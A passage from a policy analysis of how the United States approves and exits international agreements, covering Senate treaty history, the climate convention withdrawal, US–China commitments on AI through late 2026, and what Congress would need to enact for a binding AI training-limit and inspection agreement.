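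No president has tested the theory, and Biden decided in 2021 not to rejoin Open Skies. Rademaker seems to have the better account of what senators thought they were voting for, though nothing in the wording of the 1992 resolution rules out a second ratification. A president who relied on that resolution to rejoin the climate convention would probably succeed, mainly because opponents would have as much trouble getting a court to hear their case as opponents of the withdrawal do now. But the next president could leave again with a year's notice.

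A president who wanted firmer support could seek a new two-thirds vote or ask both houses to pass a statute, though Rademaker expects senators to resist a statute.

### The No Climate Treaties Act

On 28 January 2026, the day after the second exit from Paris took effect, John Barrasso of Wyoming and 23 other Republican senators introduced the *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026*. The bill would require a president to submit any international climate agreement to the Senate as a treaty before joining or rejoining it, and it names Paris specifically. It would also bar federal spending to carry out a climate agreement to which the Senate has not consented. *GOP bill would require Senate approval for climate deals* (DiGiacomo-Rapp, 2026) reports that the aim was to stop a future Democratic president from rejoining Paris.

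The bill would strengthen the case against reusing the 1992 consent, because a later statute requiring a new vote would prevail over the old resolution. Its spending ban is less well suited to the convention, because a president could argue that the ban does not apply to a treaty that has already received the Senate's consent.

The bill has little chance of becoming law. It has no Democratic sponsors, would need 60 votes to end debate, and has not moved since its introduction, according to AIP's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026). It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Even if it passed, it would restrict only joining climate treaties, so a president could still leave one that two-thirds of the Senate had approved.

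## American commitments on AI up to December 2026

No agreement in force obliges the United States to limit advanced AI or to let foreign inspectors examine it. The United States has signed one treaty on AI but has not ratified it. Its promises to China are political commitments, which a president can abandon without a vote or a waiting period. The table lists the main American promises to other governments.

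| Promise | Legal form | Approval in the United States | How a president could end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration on responsible military use of AI, 2023 | Political commitment | Executive branch only | Stop following it |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, September 2024 | Treaty, signed but not ratified | Signature only | Announce that the United States will not become a party |
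| Human control of nuclear weapons decisions, with China, November 2024 | Political commitment | President only | Change the policy |
| Dialogue and incident channel, with China, September 2026 | Political commitment | President only | Stop taking part |
| Human involvement in military decisions, with China, November 2026 | Political commitment, known mainly from an interview | President only | Change the policy |
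| Accord on AI technology and supply networks, with eight partners, November 2026 | Probably a political commitment | Probably executive branch only | Probably by ceasing to take part |

The United States has also joined broad summit statements, such as the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. In it, 28 countries (including China) and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they set no limits either.

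### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention requires members to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States helped negotiate the convention as an observer and signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature.

The convention would require little of the companies that build frontier AI. Governments must apply it to their own use of AI, but each can choose whether to apply its rules directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies another way. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It sets no limits on what AI models can do and does not provide for inspections.

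Joe Biden seems to have left office without sending the convention to the Senate. Donald Trump had not sent it by August 2026, judging by the Foreign Relations Committee's list of treaties, but he does not appear to have renounced the US signature. His January 2026 order withdrawing the United States from international bodies named the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law, but not the AI convention.

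The United States therefore probably still has a signatory's duty not to defeat the convention's purpose, but the convention is so flexible that this duty would be hard to breach. A later president might try to join without a Senate vote, as Barack Obama did with the Paris Agreement, by arguing that American law already meets the convention's terms.

### Nuclear weapons decisions

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Biden gave up little by making the promise, because it matched existing American policy. Neither government offered the other a way to verify that it was keeping the promise.

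The following month, Congress put a similar principle into the annual defence law as a statement of policy. This makes the promise to China a little harder to abandon than the others, because a president who dropped it would also be departing from Congress's stated policy.

### The dialogue and incident channel with China

American and Chinese officials held only one round of talks on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threatened national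 security.

After the state visit, each government published its own list of results. The White House issued a fact sheet, which Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | American statement | Chinese statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
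| Dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

The two lists use different names for the technology but agree on substance, which is good written evidence that both governments accepted a dialogue and a channel. Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, while most people who use the term mean AI that would far surpass human reasoning. The difference matters little in a political commitment to talk, but a binding agreement would need one definition that both governments accepted.

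Neither statement defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what notice each side would give the other. In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

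The channel is much less definite than the Cold War "red telephone" to which some people have compared it. The 1963 hotline rested on a signed memorandum with an annex specifying the circuits and equipment. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Both were executive agreements that took effect without a Senate vote. Trump could probably put the AI channel in the same form if Xi agreed, since a promise to pass on warnings would not by itself need a new law. Requiring AI companies to report incidents to the government first probably would need one.

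The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese statement. The memorandum could help in a crisis that military AI had caused or made worse. If it is non-binding, it might fall under the reporting law's military exemption.

The Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the September results. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stable relations "more durable and institutionalized". Regular meetings might well do that, but they had barely begun, and either president could still end them.

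### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent raised expectations for the next Trump–Xi meeting in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two countries would go on competing but had to work together to reduce risks (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The leaders met in Shenzhen nine days later.

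On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He described this in several ways in the same interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
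- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

The first version covers every military decision made by AI, while the other two cover only major ones. Under the narrower versions, an air defence system could still fire at an incoming missile without human approval. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that a commander approves the whole operation.

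China's account is different again. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article does not report that both leaders agreed to this, and it does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel.

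The public evidence for the military understanding is therefore mainly Bessent's account. He was in Shenzhen and had no obvious reason to invent it, so some exchange about it very probably took place. It is much less certain that Xi thought he was making a promise. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The Lima statement is the better-documented promise because both governments published it in nearly the same words, though it covered only nuclear weapons.

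An unwritten understanding is also difficult for Congress to examine, because a promise made only in conversation may not count as an "instrument" under the reporting law.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they have tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce to settle. The summit seems unlikely to produce rules on AI, since the United States has asked the G20 not to govern the technology, according to Stan.

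### The nine-government accord

In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* reports this in one sentence, citing the Financial Times, and does not name the partners or give the accord's legal form.

The accord may resemble the Australia Group, the informal forum on chemical export controls. If so, it would be a political commitment that needs no vote in Congress, and it would not limit American AI. It is meant to protect the technology of the United States and its partners from China, while the dialogue is meant to manage risks with China. A government can do both, but Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether American safety proposals are also meant to preserve an American lead.

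### What the Trump administration would accept

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also called AI a race and said "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). When he and Xi agreed on the incident channel that week, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

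His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the United States supported dialogue, but that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This continued an earlier policy. At a Paris summit in February 2025, the United States declined to join a statement on AI that China signed, and Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

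Bessent favours an understanding with China more than any other administration official. He argued that keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". But he told CNBC that American labs had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

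These positions are fairly consistent. The administration has accepted warnings, exchanges of information and a general principle about human control, none of which would slow an American company, but it has objected to international bodies with authority over AI. An inspection system like the one for chemical weapons would be hard to reconcile with that objection. A limit agreed and checked by only two countries might be easier to defend, because it would not be "global governance" in the usual sense. Trump's view of AI as a race to win would still be an obstacle.

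### Positions in Congress

On 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, 17 senators wrote to Trump about the talks. *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, says the letter called for a formal agreement with China on developing, testing and using frontier AI. The senators wanted the talks to cover human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". The September statements did not include standards or verification.

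The passages in the press release do not specify whether the agreement should be an Article II treaty. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called more specifically for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went further with a bill unveiled the same day. It would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Companies would have to submit their plans before developing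 a model and get approval before releasing it.

The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements banning superintelligence. That instruction would probably not count as approval of a finished agreement. A president might also treat it as advice, as presidents often have when Congress tells them what to negotiate. The Jackson amendment of 1972 had influence mainly because senators would later vote on the arms treaty it asked for.

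Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Their concern is serious because Chinese developers could catch up while American companies waited. A domestic pause would also leave a president with less to offer China in return for a ban. But with the law already in place, a president could credibly promise to restrain American companies, whereas Obama and Biden could not make credible promises on climate targets or Iran. The bill will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

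Not all Republicans outside the administration share Trump's view. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, called in September for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi to end "reckless competition". He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban, preferring a "more measured approach". In 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit advanced AI systems to government testing. The bill deals with domestic safety, so it is only weak evidence that Hawley would vote for an agreement with China.

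## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The Senate approved four of the seven Article II treaties in the table below, rejected two and never voted on the other. Democratic presidents submitted all three that failed. They also won approval for two, the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START, but offered concessions outside the treaty both times.

| Agreement | Route | Vote | President's party | Side payments | New law or money needed | How long it lasted |
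| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Versailles, 1919–20 | Article II treaty | Senate 49–35 at best, 56 needed | Democratic | None | Money for the League | Never joined |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Article II treaty | Senate 88–2 | Republican | New submarine and bomber | No | 30 years |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Statute | Senate 88–2, House 308–4 on the final text | Republican | Same as for the ABM Treaty | No | Five years, then observed informally |
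| Algiers Accords, 1981 | President alone | None | Democratic | None | No, existing law and practice | Still blocking lawsuits in 2003 |
| UN climate convention, 1992 | Article II treaty | Senate voice vote | Republican | None | Little | Until February 2027 |
| NAFTA, 1993 | Statute | Senate 61–38, House 234–200 | Signed by a Republican, submitted by a Democrat | Side agreements on labour and environment | Yes, in the same statute | Until 2020, then replaced |
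| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Article II treaty | Senate 74–26 | Signed by a Republican, submitted by a Democrat | Merger of foreign affairs agencies | Yes, passed 18 months later | Since 1997 |
| Test ban, 1999 | Article II treaty | Senate 48–51 | Democratic | Safeguards, mostly existing policy | Money for monitoring | Never in force |
| Law of the Sea, 1994–2012 | Article II treaty | None | Submitted by a Democrat, backed by both parties' presidents | None | Almost none | Never joined |
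| New START, 2010 | Article II treaty | Senate 71–26 | Democratic | $85 billion plan for the weapons complex | No | 15 years |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political commitment | Opponents could not end debate | Democratic | None | No, existing waivers | About two and a half years |
| Paris Agreement, 2016 | Executive agreement | None | Democratic | None | No, existing statutes | Two spells of four and nearly five years |
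| Islamabad memorandum, 2026 | President alone, legal status unclear | None | Republican | None | Yes, to repeal sanctions | A few weeks |

The way an agreement was approved is a poor predictor of how long it lasted. Congress never voted on the Algiers Accords, yet they outlasted New START, largely because Ronald Reagan chose to honour them and American companies depended on them. Donald Trump is withdrawing the United States from the climate convention even though no senator opposed it.

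These agreements are well known because people fought over them or because they set precedents. Most American agreements are much more routine.

### Fewer treaties, and fewer binding agreements of any kind

Hathaway's *Treaties' End* counts 375 Article II treaties and 2,744 executive agreements made by the United States between 1980 and 2000, which puts treaties at 12 percent of the total. Their true share was lower, because the count leaves out the executive agreements that most obviously rested on the president's authority alone. Malis and Thrall (2025) put executive agreements at 95 percent of the total for 1989 to 2016.

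Presidents have also been sending the Senate far fewer treaties. The figures below are from *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023).

| President | Treaties sent to the Senate | Executive agreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton | About 23 a year | 257 a year |
| George W. Bush | About 12 a year | 230 a year |
| Obama | About 5 a year | 148 a year |
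| Trump, first term | 5 in three and a half years | 108 in 2017, 68 in 2020 |
| Biden, to the end of 2022 | 3 in two years | 75 in 2021, 62 in 2022 |

(The executive agreement counts for Trump and Biden come from a State Department series that seems to include fewer agreements. It shows 102 for 2016, well below Obama's average.)

Executive agreements also declined, which Senate opposition can't easily explain because few of them need a new vote in Congress. But from Clinton to Obama, the yearly number of treaties fell by 78 percent and the number of executive agreements by only 42 percent. Senate opposition may well explain some of that difference. Lower demand for new treaties may also have contributed, since extradition and tax treaties made up 46 percent of Hathaway's total, and a country that already has them with most of its partners needs fewer new ones.

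Approvals must have fallen along with submissions. The Senate consented to all 375 of Hathaway's treaties, or roughly 36 per two-year Congress. Obama sent about ten per Congress and Biden only three in his first, so recent Congresses could have matched the old rate only by clearing a large backlog. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's list for August 2026 suggests that the current Congress has done very little. It shows one treaty for this Congress, dated the last week of Biden's presidency, and no later action on any treaty. Trump therefore appears to have sent the Senate no treaties in the first nineteen months of his second term.

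Political commitments have probably replaced some of the missing agreements. Bradley and colleagues built one database of more than 800 joint statements, which leaders and ministers issue after meetings, and another of more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements. They collected the agreements from agency websites and through freedom-of-information requests to 23 agencies, three of which they sued. They conclude that the government's reliance on such agreements has accelerated since 2005, and that most of the consequential agreements of the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations were non-binding.

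They acknowledge that their data are incomplete. Older records are harder to find, which could make the growth look steeper than it was. In response to their lawsuit, the Defense Department alone identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements, according to Molly Nixon (2026) in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. That total is more than twice the number of formal agreements in the database.

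Most of the formal agreements in the database cover routine work between agencies. Bradley and colleagues searched the texts for key terms and found regulatory cooperation in 57 percent, information exchange in 53 percent and inspections in 20 percent. Finding the word "inspection" in a text doesn't show how much access a government promised.

### Why the Senate rejects so few treaties

Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements involving the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia since 1945. Congress approved 13 of them. The Senate rejected only the test ban, and Carter withdrew SALT II.

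Counting only rejections makes approval look easier than it is, because most treaties that would lose never reach a vote. A president who expects to lose can choose another route or drop the idea before negotiations start. If the president submits the treaty anyway, it usually stays pending, because opponents can keep it off the floor and supporters would rather wait than lose. The Law of the Sea Convention had 34 declared opponents, and the Chemical Weapons Convention was short of votes in 1996, yet neither counts as a rejection.

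Both rejections in the table happened because supporters made unusual mistakes. Wilson told Democrats to vote against the version that could have passed, and in 1999 Democrats demanded a vote without knowing that Jon Kyl already had more than enough votes to defeat the treaty. Without those mistakes, the Senate would probably have left both treaties pending.

Treaties that win approval may also have waited years for it. Kreps and colleagues' list includes two treaties limiting underground nuclear explosions, signed in 1974 and 1976. The Senate approved both in 1990, by 98 votes to 0.

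The share of Senate votes that succeed is therefore a poor guide for a president deciding whether to negotiate a treaty. The relevant figure would be the share of treaties presidents seriously considered that the Senate went on to approve, but nobody keeps a list of the treaties presidents have considered.

### How presidents choose a route

Hathaway wanted to know whether any principle determines which agreements go to the Senate. She sorted the agreements of 1980 to 2000 by subject, then searched federal statutes to see whether Congress had authorised executive agreements in each area. All the agreements on extradition and human rights were treaties, as were all 15 significant arms control agreements. Trade agreements mostly rested on statutes. On investment, she counted 43 treaties and 77 executive agreements.

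Hathaway found no persuasive reason for these divisions. Treaties were more likely than executive agreements to have many parties (35 percent compared with 6 percent), but most agreements with many parties were still executive agreements. The State Department gives its officials eight factors to consider, and Hathaway thinks only two of them, past practice and the preference of Congress, help in choosing between a treaty and a statute.

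She argues that trade agreements moved to statutes in the twentieth century, when the United States gave up protectionism and began negotiating mutual tariff cuts, and that human rights agreements stayed with the Senate because of the 1950s fight over Senator Bricker's proposed amendment. Some of his supporters feared that human rights agreements would be used to challenge racial segregation.

The evidence for this is good on trade and human rights, but her categories are broad. Of the 77 executive agreements on investment, 74 dealt with "investment incentives", so they may have served a different purpose from the 43 treaties. She also put 782 of the executive agreements in an "other" category without tracing the statutes behind them. The United States may therefore have had better reasons for some of its choices than her totals suggest. Her count does confirm that Congress rarely votes on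 finished agreements, as it did with SALT I and NAFTA. She found only nine statutes approving such agreements, though she warns that the list is probably incomplete.

The choice between binding and non-binding agreements seems to be more deliberate. Officials told Bradley and colleagues that the Environmental Protection Agency prefers non-binding agreements because Congress might cut its funding, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission favors binding ones for sharing information because they emphasize the commitment more. An antitrust official called non-binding agreements "trust-building exercises" that might lead to binding ones later.

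Foreign governments influence the choice too. George W. Bush first proposed a non-binding agreement with Russia on cutting nuclear warheads. Vladimir Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to commit the United States, and the Senate insisted on a treaty.

### Whether treaties last longer than executive agreements

Foreign governments have a reason to want the two-thirds vote if it makes agreements last. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), Julian Nyarko tested whether treaties last longer than executive agreements. He applied survival analysis, a method for comparing how long things last, to the State Department's list of agreements in force. Treaties were less likely than executive agreements to drop off the list in any given year. According to a published reply by Koremenos (2019), Nyarko says the result holds after allowing for other influences, such as which president was in office.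 He concludes that a treaty signals a stronger commitment.

There is good reason to expect such an effect. Bradley and colleagues point out that other governments can learn more about American support for an agreement from a public debate and vote than from an official's word.

But an agreement can stay on the list while the United States ignores it. The climate convention remains in force for the United States until February 2027, although American officials have already stopped attending important meetings. Agreements also leave the list when they expire on schedule, which is not a failure. The list excludes political commitments such as the 2015 Iran deal, so Nyarko's result doesn't show how much longer a treaty would have lasted.

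The larger difficulty is that presidents choose the route, and their choice depends partly on how long they expect an agreement to last. Nixon signed the two SALT I agreements on the same day and the Senate approved both by 88 votes to 2, but the ABM Treaty lasted 30 years and the Interim Agreement five. The State Department had recommended a statute for the Interim Agreement partly because it was meant to be temporary.

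Political opposition also makes the cases hard to compare. Obama made the Iran deal a political commitment mainly because the Senate would not have approved a treaty, and the party that opposed it won the next presidential election. That opposition explains both the deal's weak legal form and much of its short life. A treaty on the same terms might have lasted longer, but comparing the deal with New START can't show by how much. Statistical controls help only with differences that researchers can measure, and no database records how much opposition a president expected.

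### Why Democratic presidents pay more

Kreps and colleagues theorize that dovish presidents need side payments more than hawkish ones do. They test this by comparing two pairs of agreements, each with one agreement from a Republican presidency and one from a Democratic presidency.

In the first pair, Nixon gave up little to win approval of SALT I. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a new submarine and a new bomber, and he agreed to fund both. His adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had been "determined" to do so anyway. Carter had to offer much more for SALT II. Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator with a strong reputation on defence, wanted military spending to rise by at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3 percent. On 12 December 1979 Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the bargaining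 later that month.

The second pair is New START and the warhead treaty that Bush and Putin signed in 2002. The 2002 treaty limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads and relied on an older treaty's inspections. John Kerry complained that it was as flimsy as any treaty the Senate had considered, but the Senate approved it unanimously. New START had a lower limit and its own inspections, and Obama needed the $85 billion plan to get 71 votes.

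The pattern is convincing, but it comes from only four agreements. The pairs also differ in other ways. Russia had invaded Georgia by 2010, and New START's new inspection rules gave senators more to examine. Kreps and colleagues had no direct measure of how hawkish a politician was, so they used a scale that places politicians from left to right by their votes in Congress. That scale puts Nunn slightly to the left of the senator whose vote Carter needed, even though other senators trusted Nunn on defence.

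Of the 15 agreements on the list, Congress approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. If the two failures had fallen at random among the 15, there would be about a one in seven chance that both were signed by Democrats, so the difference could easily be chance.

The Law of the Sea Convention is a partial exception to the theory. Bush was widely seen as a hawk, and his support in 2007 still didn't win over enough Republicans. But the theory concerns arms cuts, and many of the objections to the convention were about money and international courts.

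### Would a lower threshold have saved the failures?

A simple-majority requirement would probably have saved only one of the three failed treaties in the table, the Law of the Sea Convention. Its 34 declared opponents could block a two-thirds vote, but Democrats held a majority of the Senate and would have needed few, if any, Republican votes to approve it by a simple majority. The test ban treaty fell short of a majority, and Wilson would have refused to ratify the version of the Versailles treaty that received majority support.

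NAFTA is the best evidence that the threshold matters, since its 61 Senate votes would not have been enough for a treaty.

Senate votes alone understate the effect of the two-thirds requirement, because presidents make some decisions to avoid it. Obama would have needed at least 21 Republican senators for a climate treaty, and he never asked for their votes. But the requirement has been the same since 1789, so it can't by itself explain why the number of treaties fell from about 23 a year to about five. Something else must have made two-thirds harder to reach or made treaties less useful.

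### How much polarisation explains

Republican senators' support for arms control treaties signed by Democratic presidents fell sharply over the votes that Kreps and colleagues list. Among Republicans voting, 76 percent supported the partial nuclear test ban in 1963, and 80 percent supported the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1969, when Nixon had succeeded the Democrat who signed it. Only 7 percent supported the comprehensive test ban in 1999, and about a third supported New START in 2010. Every arms control agreement on the list that a Republican president signed got at least 88 percent of the Republican vote.

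In this model, growing polarisation forces Democratic presidents to offer more in return for Senate approval, reduces the cuts they can achieve, and gives them more reason to avoid the Senate altogether. The Iran deal and the Paris Agreement fit this prediction well.

The Republican votes are harder to interpret. In the model, a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves exactly like one who is more hawkish, so voting records can't separate partisanship from genuine disagreement. The evidence from the polarised period is also limited, since the list has only two votes on Democratic presidents' arms treaties after the 1960s.

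Polarisation doesn't stop agreements that both parties want. The Senate approved the USMCA by 89 votes to 10 in 2020 and the entry of Finland and Sweden into NATO by 95 to 1 in 2022. Polarisation seems to matter most when a treaty already divides the parties. The Versailles treaty did so in November 1919, when almost every senator supported his own side's version or none.

### What control of the agenda can do

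Senators who control the agenda have strong power to delay a treaty. Jesse Helms used that power to get the foreign affairs agencies merged, and he kept the test ban treaty in committee for two years. Trent Lott used his control of the agenda to schedule the vote on the test ban before its supporters were ready.

Control of the Senate floor and the Foreign Relations Committee is much less useful for getting a treaty approved than for blocking one. Democrats controlled both in 2012, and the Senate still did not approve the Law of the Sea Convention. A later vote on the test ban would probably have failed too, since even some of the senators who asked for a delay opposed the treaty.

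Timing can matter when a treaty has close to two-thirds support. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, concluded that SALT II would have passed if the Senate had voted in the second half of August 1979. Soon afterwards, news of a Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the hearings and made senators more suspicious. Similarly, three of New START's Republican supporters were about to leave the Senate when it voted. Control over when the Senate votes therefore probably decides some close cases, but it can't explain why so many treaties lack the votes no matter when the Senate takes them up.

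### How far the terms matter

Senators care about what a treaty requires, and the clearest evidence is from climate policy. They accepted a non-binding emissions aim in 1992 without opposition, but voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against binding limits that exempted developing countries. In 1920, more than two-thirds of the senators voting wanted a firm limit on Article X, so the Versailles treaty was unlikely to pass without one.

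Better terms don't guarantee more votes, though. New START got fewer votes than the 2002 treaty even though the United States could verify it better, so senators weren't judging arms treaties mainly on verification. Equal numbers weren't essential either, since Congress approved SALT I even though it left the Soviet Union with about 550 more land-based launchers. The terms seem to limit what can pass, while party and trust in the president affect how many votes an acceptable treaty gets.

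Even this conclusion needs caution, because presidents write the terms with the Senate in mind. Obama's negotiators kept the Paris emissions targets voluntary so that he could join without a vote. With binding targets, the agreement would have needed approval from Congress and would probably have failed, or he would never have signed it. Either way, it would not count among the agreements the United States joined, and agreements made without a Senate vote would look less successful than they do now.

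## What an AI agreement would need from American law and from Congress

A president could set up an AI hotline with China without asking Congress, but could not limit how American companies train AI models inside the United States. No existing statute clearly gives the government that power. An agreement that limited training would therefore need an act of Congress, whether or not the Senate also approved it as a treaty.

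### A hypothetical agreement with China

Suppose the United States and China made a binding agreement with four duties. Most of its terms come from a draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wants governments to halt progress towards AI that surpasses humans at every mental task.

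- **Hotline.** Each government warns the other about serious AI incidents.
- **Training limit.** Nobody in either country may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training above 10²² operations needs approval in advance.
- **Chip register.** Within 120 days, each government lists every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It updates the list every 90 days.
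- **Inspections.** Inspectors continuously check how the listed clusters are used. They can also enter a suspected secret site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it.

The draft would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a strict limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times as much computation. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI only required companies to report training runs, and only those above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft's limit. Other proposals set their first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

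The example leaves out two parts of the draft that would cause further legal trouble. One bans some AI research, including publishing and teaching it, and would face a challenge under the First Amendment. The other commits countries not to treat a measured attack on a forbidden AI project as aggression. Senators would probably object to that clause, as they objected to Article X of the League Covenant, because it concerns Congress's power over war. Without the research ban, though, the training limit would gradually lose its effect, because better algorithms would let developers build stronger models with the same computation.

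| Duty | What existing powers allow | What Congress would have to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotline | An executive agreement to share warnings | A duty on companies to report incidents |
| Training limit | Nothing that clearly covers training inside the country | The limit and penalties for breaking it |
| Chip register | Compulsory reports, at least for large clusters | A lasting duty, with rules on what China may see |
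| Inspections | Mostly visits to which owners consent | Rights of entry, warrants and protection for secrets |

### What the hotline would need

The president's own authority is enough for the hotline, as it was for the Cold War agreements on nuclear accidents. Scher and colleagues include AI hotlines among the steps governments could take immediately.

The harder problem is that the government can warn China only about incidents it knows of. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Such an examination could reveal a dangerous ability before release, but it would not reliably reveal an accident during training or one involving a model that a company used only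 internally. Congress would need to require companies to report incidents promptly, and would probably need to prevent those reports from being used against them in lawsuits.

### Export controls

Export controls are the strongest power the government has used on AI so far. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force the American developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, even though the executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

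The June case shows that the government can keep a finished model off the market, at least for a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence that the government could stop a company from training one. Export controls cover technology that goes abroad and, under the "deemed exports" rule, controlled technology released to a foreign national inside the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest using this rule to contain dangerous research. It could seriously disrupt a company with many foreign researchers, but a company that trained a model in Texas with American staff and kept it there would export nothing.

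The government could put indirect pressure on such a company by refusing it licences for other exports. That would be a poor basis for an international commitment, because the company could sue and China would have no assurance that the next administration would keep up the pressure.

Export controls are better suited to tracking chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The government can therefore regulate the use of chips that have already left the country. But the rule is meant to deny computing power to China, whereas under the draft, chip sales between members would have a "presumption of approval". A president can usually relax export controls without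 Congress, so this part of a bargain might not need a vote. But if Congress wrote the controls on China into a statute, the president would have to ask Congress to change it.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government direct industry for national defence. Two of its powers are relevant to the example.

The first lets the president collect information from companies. Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on large training runs and large computing clusters. It would support much of the chip register, but Biden's reporting rule covered only clusters of roughly 100,000 H100s or more. The draft's register would start at clusters of 17 chips, so it would reach universities and small cloud companies as well as the largest developers. The government could try to extend reporting to clusters that small, but it would need to explain why national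 defence required the information.

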